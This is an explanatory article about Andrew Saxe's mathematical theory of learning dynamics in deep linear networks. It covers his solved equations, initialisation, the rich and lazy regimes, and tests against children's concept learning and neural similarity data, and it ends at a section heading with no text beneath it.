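# Andrew Saxe's theory of how deep neural networks learn

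## The laboratory and the question it studies

Andrew Saxe is a theorist of learning at University College London (UCL). He studies deep neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network has many adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually until its outputs are right. Saxe studies the order in which a network learns different parts of a task, how long each part takes, and whether children and animals learn in a similar order for similar reasons.

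Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that training a network has only four ingredients, all of which researchers can inspect: the network's architecture, the data, the task and the rule for changing the numbers. Researchers can also record each number at each step, which no one can do with the synapses of a living brain. Yet they usually cannot predict what the network will learn, in what order or when. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity. How one number changes depends on the current values of a great many others, and no one has found a simple way to describe the data.

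### Between theorists and experimenters

Saxe trained as an engineer at Princeton and then at Stanford, where he had four doctoral advisers whose fields cover most of his later work. James McClelland is a psychologist who had long used neural networks as models of the mind. Surya Ganguli is a theoretical neuroscientist who came from physics, Andrew Ng is a machine-learning researcher, and Christoph Schreiner is a physiologist of hearing. With McClelland and Ganguli, Saxe wrote the 2013 paper on deep linear networks that most of his later theory builds on. He then went to Harvard to work with Haim Sompolinsky, a physicist who applies statistical mechanics to neural networks, and to Oxford to work with the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. He stayed at Oxford as a research fellow and then as an associate professor, according to the Blavatnik Awards' profile *Andrew M. Saxe*.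 His department there was experimental psychology.

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre announced on 7 June 2021 that Andrew Saxe was moving to UCL, where two institutions share his post (*Andrew Saxe joins GCNU and SWC as Joint Group Leader*, 2021). He still holds the post and is now Professor of Theoretical Neuroscience & Machine Learning, according to the centre's *Andrew Saxe* page.

One of the two hosts, the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit (the "GCNU" of the announcement), dates from 1998. Its staff of about 50 theorists work on mathematical models of how brains compute and on statistical machine learning. The other host, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, runs experiments on animals such as flies and rodents. Its researchers record from identified neurons and manipulate them while the animal is doing something, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Circuits and behaviour* page.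 The theorists moved into the experimenters' building in 2015 so that their offices would connect with the laboratories and the two groups would meet and collaborate, according to the foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* page.

The arrangement suits Saxe's interests. A theory of learning makes claims about how neural activity changes over days or weeks of practice, and testing them requires a laboratory that can follow an animal from its first attempts. The experimenters, in turn, need theories. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's page *Discovering how the brain gives rise to complex behaviour* describes a wealth of data about the brain but a lack of "coherent theories that can be tested in the laboratory". That lack seems to attract Saxe. When he took the job, he called neuroscience "a dusty frontier" whose basic concepts "are still up for grabs".

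Saxe's group, the Theory of Learning Lab, has two senior research fellows and three doctoral students besides Saxe, according to its Sainsbury Wellcome Centre page. They study networks wired more like a brain, with loops and top-down connections; how existing knowledge affects new learning; and nonlinear networks that must respond differently to the same input when the context changes.

### What happens in training

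A network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit holds a number called its activity. Every connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a *weight*, which multiplies the activity passing along it, and the receiving unit adds up the results. The input sets the activity of the first layer, and the activity of the last layer is the network's answer. The layers in between are called hidden, and the pattern of activity an input produces there is its *hidden representation*. If a canary and a salmon produce almost the same pattern halfway through the network, the later layers receive little information that distinguishes them.

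In most networks each hidden unit also changes the sum it receives, for instance by passing on positive sums and replacing negative ones with zero. This step, called the nonlinearity, lets a network solve problems that weighted sums alone cannot, but it also causes much of the mathematical difficulty.

Training needs a measure of *error*, commonly the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one, averaged over the examples. *Gradient descent* calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. The weights' starting values are called the *initialisation*.

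A network's starting weights strongly affect how fast it learns. Saxe begins *Models of representation learning dynamics*, his 2025 lectures at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica, with a chain that has one unit in each layer, an input of 1 and a target output of 2. Suppose the chain has two weights, so its output is their product. If both weights start at 1, the output is 1 and the squared error is also 1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises each weight to 1.2 and the output to 1.44. If both weights start at 0.1, the output is only 0.01 and the error is nearly 4, but the same step raises each weight to just 0.14 and the output to about 0.02. The second chain learns more slowly despite its larger error because the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other, which is tiny. In a network with only one weight, a single step of the same size raises the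 output from 0.01 to 0.41.

None of this is visible in the finished networks, which all output 2. It is part of the *learning dynamics*, the way the weights, error and representations change during training.

### A network simple enough to solve

Nobody can follow such arithmetic by hand for millions of weights, so researchers usually run the training on a computer and observe the result. Saxe objects that "simulations study specific cases, whereas a mathematical approach can identify general principles" (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, *Associate Professor Andrew Saxe named a 2023 Blavatnik Awards in the UK*, 2023).

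His alternative is to replace the full network with what he calls a surrogate model, a simpler network that keeps the features he cares about and that he can solve. He explains why in the Cargèse lectures, part of the Cargese2025 school for statistical physicists and machine-learning researchers. He argues that a theory of learning should start from the data, the architecture and the learning algorithm, and derive from them how fast a network trains, how well it performs and what representations it forms. But he sees "little hope for a complete theory with arbitrary nonlinearities".

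Saxe starts with the deep linear network, a simplified stand-in that has the layers of an ordinary network but not its nonlinearity. The two-weight chain above is a very small example. A deep linear network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, which a network with no hidden layer can also do, but it learns differently because its weights multiply each other. That multiplication caused the slow start in the chain. If a deep linear network reproduces some quirk of learning that a one-layer network lacks, then depth is enough to cause the quirk, and an explanation does not need the nonlinearity. Simon and colleagues observe that physicists have long worked this way, using solvable cases such as the hydrogen atom and the swinging spring, and call Saxe's early work on deep linear networks "canonical".

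A solution of the linear surrogate might not apply to other networks or to brains, so the equations need different kinds of tests. Simulations can show whether ordinary nonlinear networks follow the same course of learning. Testing whether brains learn this way requires studies of people and animals. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Andrew Saxe* page, the lab's cases range from visual learning in rodents to memory and the development of concepts in humans.

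Dropping the nonlinearity simplifies the data as well. When each item in the training set has an input unit of its own, a deep linear network's average course of learning depends on the examples only through one table, which records how strongly each item goes with each property. Saxe illustrates this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots, and each item also has one property to itself: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has leaves and the rose has petals. (The example overlooks the leaves of roses.)

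The *singular value decomposition*, a standard technique in algebra, rewrites any such table as a list of patterns ranked by strength. Each pattern, or *mode*, links a contrast among the items to a contrast among the properties. If 1 in the table means an item has a property and 0 means it does not, the list is as follows.

| Items | Properties | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| All four alike | Growing, above all | 2.6 |
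| Canary and salmon against oak and rose | Moving against having roots | 1.7 |
| Canary against salmon | Flying against swimming | 1 |
| Oak against rose | Leaves against petals | 1 |

The modes add up to the original table. For flying, the mode that treats all four items alike contributes 0.25 to each. The animal-plant mode adds 0.25 to the two animals and subtracts 0.25 from the two plants, which brings the plants to 0. The canary-salmon mode adds 0.5 to the canary and subtracts 0.5 from the salmon, so the canary ends at 1 and the salmon at 0. Broad distinctions are stronger in this example because more of the table depends on them. A mode's strength is its *singular value*, and Saxe's solution for deep linear networks is an equation for how the network learns each mode over time.

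### What deep networks can tell neuroscience

Saxe gave his fullest public account of what such models are good for in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020), written with Summerfield and their Oxford colleague Stephanie Nelli. They addressed neuroscientists who had become excited about deep networks, with some reason. Networks trained to label photographs develop features that nobody designed by hand. Their early layers detect edges and orientations, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex, and their later layers group objects in roughly the way that higher visual areas in monkeys do.

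Some researchers had drawn the radical conclusion that neuroscientists should specify the architecture, the learning rule and the quantity to minimise, train the network, and give up on interpreting the result, since they considered brains no more interpretable than networks. Saxe and colleagues welcome the idea that computation can emerge from experience with natural sights and sounds, but they resist the rest of the programme. They ask what hypothesis about the brain is left to test if neural computation comes out of blind optimisation. They also worry that comparing architectures to see which one behaves most like an animal is little different from ordinary AI research and ignores decades of knowledge about real brains.

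They also think that researchers had overstated the resemblance between networks and brains. The best image classifiers explained 60% of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area in monkeys, but networks that were substantially worse at classifying images explained just 5% less. In human brain scans, trained networks beat untrained ones, which still had their random initial weights, by only about 5 to 10% in most visual regions. If a network with random weights matches the brain almost as well as a trained one, the match is poor evidence that the trained network and the brain have learned the same thing. Networks also made mistakes that people and monkeys tended not to make, such as confusing dogs with guitars. These examples come from the networks of 2020, but the statistical worry is less tied to that period, because a researcher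 can find a good linear fit between two sets of activity even when the underlying codes are very different.

The article instead recommends comparing how networks and brains learn. A deep linear network and a shallow one reach the same solution, but only the deep one passes through distinct stages on the way, so an experimenter who measures only the end of training would miss the difference.

The article's worked example is perceptual learning, in which a person or animal practises a fine visual judgement, such as which way a striped pattern tilts. Under gradient descent, the neurons that carry the most information about the tilt should change most. Under simple Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, the most active neurons should change most, and these may be different cells. Gradient descent also predicts earlier and larger changes in higher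 visual areas than in lower ones, whereas one predictive-coding scheme, in which higher areas send negative feedback to lower ones, predicts the reverse. Saxe and colleagues judge that existing recordings and behaviour fit gradient descent well, but they do not say which algorithm the brain uses. One reason for caution is that in gradient descent the right change at one synapse depends on its effects through all the later layers, and they call explaining how a real neuron could get that information a "grand challenge".

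Saxe and his co-authors acknowledge that idealised models assume things that are false of biology, including purely linear neurons and infinitely wide layers, and that their lessons might not scale. They reply that the models yield specific predictions that an experiment can refute, and that the alternative is to pile up simulations which "outpace our conceptual insight". This reply seems right but incomplete. A refutable prediction gives experimenters something to test, but it doesn't guarantee that a mechanism found in a linear network also operates in a nonlinear one. For perceptual learning, they could report that the same effects do appear in nonlinear networks. They had no general result to cite, and there still is none. Simon and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026 and found a growing number of solvable nonlinear models that each capture part of the behaviour, but no framework that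 unites them.

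## Solving the training of a deep linear network

By 2013 researchers had often seen a network's error stay almost flat for a long stretch of training and then drop suddenly. They had several explanations for these plateaus, including gradients that shrink as they pass back through the layers, but no formula for how long a plateau would last. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived such a formula for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

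### Linear outputs, nonlinear learning

The smallest deep linear network has two layers of weights. It multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. The output is linear in the input, so doubling the input doubles the output. But doubling all the weights quadruples the output. Gradient descent therefore changes each weight at a rate that depends on products of up to three weights, which makes the learning nonlinear.

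For very small steps, the weights follow two equations:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ)W₁ᵀ

Here τ is the inverse of the step size, and the superscript T denotes the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Σ contains the correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs, and Σₓ contains the correlations among the inputs. The term in brackets is the part of the task that the network has yet to learn. Each layer's weights change in proportion to this term multiplied by the other layer's weights, which is why the two-weight chain started slowly.

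### From two matrices to one equation

Nobody can solve these equations directly for every task and every set of starting weights, so Saxe and his co-authors simplified them in steps. They first assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes Σₓ the identity matrix and removes it from the equations. Engineers often transform real data to have this property, a step they call whitening. With whitened inputs, learning depends on the data only through Σ, as in the animals-and-plants example.

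The second step is a change of variables based on the input-output modes of Σ, each of which has a strength s. Saxe and colleagues follow the weights between each mode's input pattern and the hidden units, rather than between each individual input and the hidden units, and do the same on the output side. Each mode has a list of incoming weights, **a**, and a list of outgoing weights, **b**, both with one entry per hidden unit. The network's current strength for the mode is the dot product **a**·**b**, and training should bring it to s.

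In these variables the error has two parts. The first is the squared gap between **a**·**b** and s, summed over the modes. It makes a mode's incoming and outgoing weights grow together and point the same way. The second penalises any overlap between the incoming weights of one mode and the outgoing weights of another, which pushes different modes apart in the hidden layer. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network learns only the strongest ones. Every other resting point is a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to lower error. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had worked out this landscape in 1989, so it was already clear where training would end, but not how long it would take.

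The competition between modes is what makes the equations hard, and the third step removes it by a special choice of starting weights. Each mode gets its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others, and its incoming and outgoing weights both lie along that direction. The overlaps are then zero, and they stay zero throughout training. Each mode needs only two numbers, the lengths a and b of its incoming and outgoing weights:

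τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

These equations also describe the two-weight chain, where s was 2. Saxe notes that a full network acts like several such chains side by side.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and their difference, a² − b², never changes. Small random starting weights make a and b about equal, because both are the lengths of random lists of the same size. Setting a = b and writing u for the product ab leaves one equation for the strength of the mode:

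τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

### Stronger modes first

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing towards a ceiling. If u₀ is the mode's strength at the start, its solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow while the factor u is small, which produces the plateau. It then speeds up, and slows again near the target as the factor s − u becomes small. Growing from a small strength ε to within ε of the target takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

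If the modes have the strengths in the animals-and-plants table (2.6, 1.7 and 1) and all start at 0.001, they reach half their final strength at about 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5, with time in units of τ. Smaller starting weights delay a mode's rise but don't slow it. The weakest mode takes about 2.4 units to reach a tenth of its final strength and another 2.2 to go from a tenth to nine tenths. If it starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8 units to reach a tenth, and the rise to nine tenths still takes 2.2.

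A network with one layer of weights behaves differently, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed by solving both cases side by side. The strength v of a mode in the one-layer network follows τ dv/dt = s − v, and the solution is

v(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + v₀e^(−t/τ)

The strength s does not appear in the exponents, so starting from near zero, every mode reaches half its final strength after about 0.7 units of time, without a plateau. Both networks reach the same solution, so the order of learning comes from the extra layer.

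### Theory against simulation

The formula is exact only for the special starting weights, and setting those requires already knowing the task's modes. To test whether it also describes ordinary training, Saxe and colleagues built a data set of 32 uncorrelated input patterns, each with 1,000 features. They generated each feature by passing a value down a five-level branching tree, with a one-in-ten chance of it flipping at each branch, which gives modes of many strengths. They then trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a second network whose hidden units applied tanh, a smooth function that flattens for large inputs.

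Both networks learned the modes along S-shaped curves close to the predicted ones. The researchers also measured how much the simulated half-learning times differed from the predictions over 100 runs, because competition between modes and the flattening of tanh can both delay learning.

The agreement in the linear network is good evidence that the special starting weights are a harmless simplification when the actual starting weights are small. The tanh result is weaker evidence, because tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs, so a tanh network that starts with small weights is almost linear early in training. The researchers did not expect their solution to stay accurate once such a network became strongly nonlinear, and they called the match "likely to be problem dependent".

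### A hundred layers

The same method works for any number of layers if the modes start out separate in all of them. With D layers of weights of equal strength, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D)(s − u)

Setting D = 1 gives the one-layer network, and D = 2 gives the S-shaped curve. In a very deep network the rate depends on u², so a small starting strength slows learning much more. The factor D speeds learning up, and very deep networks would learn almost instantly if the step size could stay the same. In practice, large steps overshoot, and the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

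After allowing for this, Saxe and colleagues found that an infinitely deep network takes longer to train than one with a single hidden layer by only a finite amount, proportional to s/u₀. The difference can still be large. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, their formulas give about 14 units of time for a single hidden layer and about 1,000 for infinite depth.

They tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, counting the input and output layers. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units. For each of 15 depths, they tried 20 step sizes and kept the one that learned fastest. Learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best step size fell as predicted. They measured learning time in training steps rather than computing time, and each step takes longer to compute in a deeper network. The linear networks also classified digits far worse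 than nonlinear ones do, so the experiment is evidence only about learning speed.

In that experiment, each mode's overall strength started at 0.001 regardless of depth. Ordinary small random weights don't keep the starting strength constant across depths, because the strengths of the layers multiply. If each layer starts a mode at 0.1, ten layers together start it at one ten-billionth. Saxe notes in the Cargèse lectures that with such weights the delay in learning grows exponentially with depth. Fast learning in a deep network requires starting weights whose product is neither tiny nor huge.

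One way to get them was pretraining, a method engineers already used, in which each layer first learns to reproduce its own input. In a linear network, this leaves the modes separate and their strengths near 1 if the main directions of variation in the inputs match the input patterns of the task. MNIST approximately meets this condition, and a five-layer linear network learned it faster after pretraining than from small random weights, even counting the pretraining time.

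Another popular method was to draw each weight from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√N, where N is the number of units in a layer. This scaling keeps a typical signal at about the same length from layer to layer. Learning time on MNIST still grew with depth, although many engineers had expected the scaling to prevent this.

This happens because individual directions can differ greatly from the average. A random Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and multiplying many such matrices exaggerates these differences. A signal that lost a quarter of its length at each of 20 layers would keep only 0.3% of it. When Saxe and colleagues multiplied random 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, most of the singular values of the product became vanishingly small while a few became very large. The error signal travels back through the same product, so the early layers receive almost no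 information about most directions.

A random *orthogonal* matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. With orthogonal starting weights, learning time on MNIST did not grow with depth, and the results were indistinguishable from those of pretraining. At the depths then common in applications, around six layers, the advantage over Gaussian weights was modest.

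Saxe and colleagues proposed *dynamical isometry* as a general condition for fast training. It requires nearly all the singular values that govern how errors travel back through a network to be similar in size. They found that untrained tanh networks of 100 layers nearly meet this condition if the weights are orthogonal and have the right overall scale. This part of the work did carry over to nonlinear networks. Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues later calculated the full range of singular values for such networks and showed that orthogonal weights speed up their training. Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended the idea to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and trained networks of 10,000 layers without the usual normalisation tricks, according to a review by Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) in *Neural networks*.

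### From rich to lazy learning

The 2013 solution assumes whitened inputs, squared error, very small steps and special starting weights. Saxe and his co-authors relaxed the first assumption by extending the solution to correlated inputs whose main directions of variation line up with the task's input patterns. The assumption of very small steps is harder to relax. Most engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still describes the effect of this method on fully connected linear networks that start from small weights as an open problem.

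The starting weights matter most, because they determine whether a network learns in stages. A network in the *rich* regime reshapes its hidden representations to suit the task, while one in the *lazy* regime fits the task with weight changes so small that its representations stay almost the same. Simon and colleagues trace the distinction to studies of infinitely wide networks, and report that researchers later found the same behaviour at ordinary widths, where scaling up a network's output makes learning lazier. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that width alone does not determine the regime, since a suitable choice of starting weights can make a narrow network lazy or keep an infinitely wide one from being lazy.

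Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, a paper that Saxe co-supervised, solved a family of cases that runs from one regime to the other. They kept two layers of weights, whitened inputs and squared error, and required the hidden layer to be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The starting weights must satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix and λ is any number. Kenji Fukumizu in 1998 and Lukas Braun and colleagues in 2022 had solved the case λ = 0, in which the two layers are equally strong. A positive λ makes the second layer stronger, and a negative λ the first. Within this family the weights need not line up with the modes of the task, as they had to in 2013.

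If the weights do line up, the effect of λ follows from the equations for a and b. The condition fixes b² − a² at λ, the quantity that never changes during training, and the strength of a mode then obeys

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(s − u)

When λ is 0, the learning curve is S-shaped, as before. When |λ| is very large, the square root is almost constant, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, |λ|/τ, as in a single-layer network. A network whose first layer starts small can therefore avoid a plateau if its second layer is strong, because the first layer can then learn quickly from the start.

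The relative strength of the layers is one of three influences on the regime, and the overall size of the weights is another. When λ = 0, small weights give S-shaped learning curves and very large weights give exponential ones. But Dominé and colleagues prove that a network with λ = 0 and equal numbers of inputs and outputs ends with hidden representations that mirror the task, whatever the overall size of its weights. When the weights of such a network are very large, two common signs of the regime, the shape of the learning curve and the change in representations, therefore indicate different regimes.

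The third influence is the shape of the network. The researchers tracked its effect with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In lazy learning the kernel stays nearly constant. A network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs becomes lazy when λ is large, whether positive or negative. One with more inputs than outputs becomes lazy only when λ is large and positive. When λ is large and negative, its strong first layer passes on only some directions of the input, and these may not contain the solution. The network starts out lazy, gets as close to the solution as those directions allow, and then has to rotate its first layer, which the researchers call delayed rich learning. For a network with more outputs than inputs, the signs are reversed.

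Dominé and colleagues argue that their condition is realistic because common random initialisations approach it as layers become wider. They prove this only for the individual entries of the matrices. A wide random network can match λI closely in every entry and still differ from it in some directions, because the singular values of a random Gaussian matrix keep their spread at any size, as the 2013 paper had noted. They also leave networks with more than two layers of weights to future work.

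Even so, the wider family corrects an odd prediction of the λ = 0 solution. Suppose a network has learned an association and the task then reverses it, so that s becomes −s. If a and b are equal, their product is a square and cannot be negative. The product shrinks towards zero and stays there, although in simulations rounding errors eventually push it away from zero. With any other λ, the network learns the reversal. Dominé and colleagues suggest that differences in λ might explain why animals vary in how they handle such reversals, but they did not compare the theory with animal data.

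## Testing the theory on children's concepts and animal learning

Saxe and colleagues made the theory's most developed comparison with living learners in *A mathematical theory of semantic development*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. They wanted to explain several patterns that psychologists had long observed in children. Children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. Their concepts can change little for long periods and then reorganise suddenly. During the periods of little change, children may firmly believe things they cannot have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones.

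Psychologists had already proposed that children learn by revising intuitive theories about the world, a view called the "theory-theory". In Bayesian models, a learner instead weighs possible structures, such as trees or rings, against the evidence. Saxe and colleagues object that these accounts require initial theories or a list of candidate structures before learning can begin, and that neither explains how neurons could carry out the learning. Timothy Rogers and McClelland had shown in 2004 that a simulated nonlinear network could learn such structure from examples alone. The linear model behaves similarly, and researchers can use its equations to explain why.

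### A child as a network

The model represents a child as a network that receives an item and predicts its properties. For example, the child might see a canary and notice that it flies. Gradient descent then reduces the difference between the network's prediction and what the child observed. The network starts with small random weights, which represent a child who knows almost nothing. Because the weights start small, the network learns the strongest modes of its table of items and properties first, and it learns each mode along an S-shaped curve.

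This explains the order in children only if broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones. Saxe and colleagues proved that they are when the properties come from a branching tree like the one in their 2013 simulations. Items with a more recent common ancestor in the tree share more properties, and modes that separate large branches always have larger singular values than modes that separate small ones. The time needed to learn each level grows roughly with the square root of its number of nodes. If every node has four branches, then, other things being equal, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

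### The salmon that can fly

The paper illustrates false beliefs with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, giving the oak bark instead of leaves. The figures below are a new calculation adapted from that example. The modes have the same strengths as before and again start at 0.001, so the half-learning times are still about 1.5τ, 2.2τ and 3.5τ. (The paper's own simulation rescales the table and starts at 0.0001.)

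The two broadest modes each add 0.25 to the network's score for "salmon can fly", and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5. The network learns the positive contributions first, so the score climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back to 0.

| Network's score | At 1.5τ | At 2.6τ | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary can fly | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Salmon can fly | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Oak can fly | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
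| New fact about the canary, applied to the salmon | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| New fact about the canary, applied to the oak | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The total error over all items and properties never rises during this time. Gradient descent follows the direction that reduces this total fastest, which temporarily worsens the prediction for one property of one fish. Smaller starting weights make the effect stronger. If every mode starts at one millionth, the salmon's score peaks at about 0.48, and the delay between learning the animal–plant mode and the canary–salmon mode roughly doubles.

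A one-layer network never makes this mistake. It learns all its modes at the same rate, so if it starts from zero, the contributions to the salmon's score cancel at every moment. Saxe and colleagues proved that every score in such a network moves steadily from its starting value to its final one, whatever the table contains.

The last two rows of the table concern how children extend new facts to other things. A young child who hears that canaries are warm-blooded may extend the fact to distantly related things, while an older child extends it only to close relatives. The model network stores a new fact about item i by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. It then applies the fact to item j with strength **h**ⱼ·**h**ᵢ / |**h**ᵢ|², where **h** is an item's hidden representation. Early in training, the hidden representations are nearly alike, so a new fact spreads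 to everything. As the network learns more distinctions, the representations become less alike and new facts spread less.

### Categories strong enough to learn

Some categories are much easier to learn than others. People readily learn the category of dogs, but hardly anyone forms a category of red things that cannot swim. An influential proposal held that a good category is a tight cluster of items that share many features. Critics found this circular, because a learner must know which features matter to identify the members, but can only learn which features matter from the members.

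Saxe and colleagues gave the idea a formula. Suppose the world contains N_o items and N_f features, and a category consists of K_o of the items and K_f of the features. Each of the category's features appears in each of its members with probability p, and every other pairing of an item with a feature occurs with a lower probability q. The coherence of the category is then

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

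If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. When C is above 1, the network recovers the category more accurately as C grows. The paper's example is a category of 40 items and 40 features in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features. If the ratio in square brackets is 1, as it is when p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, C is about 1.26 and the network learns the category. With 35 items and 35 features, C would be 0.97, too low for the network to learn the category. The network avoids the circularity because each mode specifies both a set of items and a set of features, and gradient descent learns the two at once.

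The theory is less successful at explaining which names people prefer. People are quicker to call something a bird than an animal or a robin, but for simple tree-structured data the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest category. To give "bird" the advantage, the researchers had to assume that birds and other groups at the same level tend to have opposite features. They point out that the naming results come mostly from older children and adults, so these results need not contradict the broad-to-fine order in infants.

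### Evidence and objections

The model matches children's learning qualitatively, as Saxe and colleagues say. It reproduces the order of learning, the sudden transitions and the occurrence of false beliefs, but the researchers did not fit it to the ages at which children learn particular distinctions or to how often they hold particular false beliefs. Their quantitative tests compare the theory's formulas with simulated networks, not with data from children. For category coherence, for instance, simulations with different category sizes and noise levels all fell on the single curve that the theory predicts, which is good evidence that the mathematics is correct.

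Two replies to Rogers and McClelland's earlier simulations raise objections that also apply to the linear model. In one, *The development of modeling or the modeling of development?*, Rakison and Lupyan (2008) agree that children learn from features that vary together, but argue that the simulations leave out how labels affect the way children form categories, and the constraints on learning that emerge as children grow. The linear model does not address either objection, and it could include a name only as one more input or property, with no special effect on how a category forms.

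Marcus and Keil (2008), in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition*, call the simulations "seriously underconstrained" and "importantly incomplete". The linear model is less underconstrained, because once the table is fixed, the course of learning depends only on the step size and the starting weights, though a researcher still chooses the table. The model is still incomplete, and Saxe and his co-authors concede much of this. They list causal reasoning, understanding other minds and responding to context among the abilities that require nonlinear processing.

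The choice of table matters because real categories do not form a perfect tree. Sex, for example, cuts across species. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe, in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, found cross-cutting structure in a natural data set and cautioned against relying on hierarchical clustering. The deep linear network can learn cross-cutting distinctions as separate modes, but the order of learning then depends on their strengths, so broad categories need not come first. The main solution also assumes that different items produce unrelated inputs, whereas real canaries and robins look alike. In a special case that Saxe and colleagues could solve, perceptual similarities sped up learning when they matched the distinctions in the task and slowed it when they did not.

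### When similar representations are informative

The 2019 paper also makes a claim about brains. Neuroscientists often describe a brain area with a similarity matrix, which records how alike its activity is for each pair of stimuli. In high-level visual areas, these matrices are similar across people, and even between people and monkeys, although individual neurons respond very differently.

Saxe and colleagues showed that two linear networks trained on the same task must have identical similarity matrices if both solve it with the smallest possible weights. Their hidden representations then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which changes what each unit does but not the similarities. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this condition, while networks that start from large ones can end with different matrices. They speculated that humans and monkeys have similar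 matrices because their brains learn nearly optimally from similar surroundings.

They also derived the more precise prediction that, in a network with the smallest weights, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden layer's. In the four-item example, the distinction between animals and plants is 1.7 times as strong as the one between canary and salmon in the hidden layer, but three times as strong in the output. When the paper appeared, some evidence suggested that categories were sharper in behaviour than in neural activity, but nobody had tested the exact relation in detail.

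Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined what happens without the condition on the weights. They derived every combination of weights with which a two-layer linear network can solve a given task, provided its hidden layer is wide enough. There are infinitely many, because multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix, and the second layer's by its inverse, changes the hidden representation but not the output. The researchers used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

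The same freedom undermines two common ways of comparing brains with networks: predicting one system's activity from the other's by linear regression, and correlating their similarity matrices. Braun and colleagues applied both methods to simulated networks whose weights wandered at random among solutions. The regression scores depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. The correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably unless something constrained the weights. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence of similar function when the constraints are unknown, which is also a problem for interpreting trained AI models.

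The two-weight chain from the summer-school lectures shows which constraints help. The chain doubles its input whether both weights are √2 or one is 0.1 and the other 20. Noise in the input affects both versions equally, because only the product of the weights matters. Noise in the weights affects the unequal pair more, because any disturbance to the small weight is multiplied by 20. For small independent disturbances, the squared error is about 100 times larger than with equal weights.

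Braun and colleagues proved the general version. Requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights determines the similarity matrix, because this robustness requires small hidden activity and small output weights. Penalising the total size of the weights also determines the matrix, but robustness to input noise and good performance on new examples do not. The weight-noise and weight-size requirements give different matrices unless the inputs are whitened, so two networks that compute the same function may have different similarity matrices even if each meets one of these requirements.

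Part of this result extends to nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST digits, then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its classifications of the whole training set did not change. They also rewrote trained networks without changing their output, for example by duplicating hidden units or adding units with no effect. Most of the rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed their weights. These were chosen examples, though, and nobody has a full description of the solutions of nonlinear networks.

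The 2025 results do not rule out the explanation for humans and monkeys, but they show that it assumes brains favour solutions that tolerate noise in the weights. This may well be true, because synapses are noisy, but Braun and colleagues did not test it on neural recordings. Their analysis also does not cover how a network reaches its solution.

### Forty mice, one task

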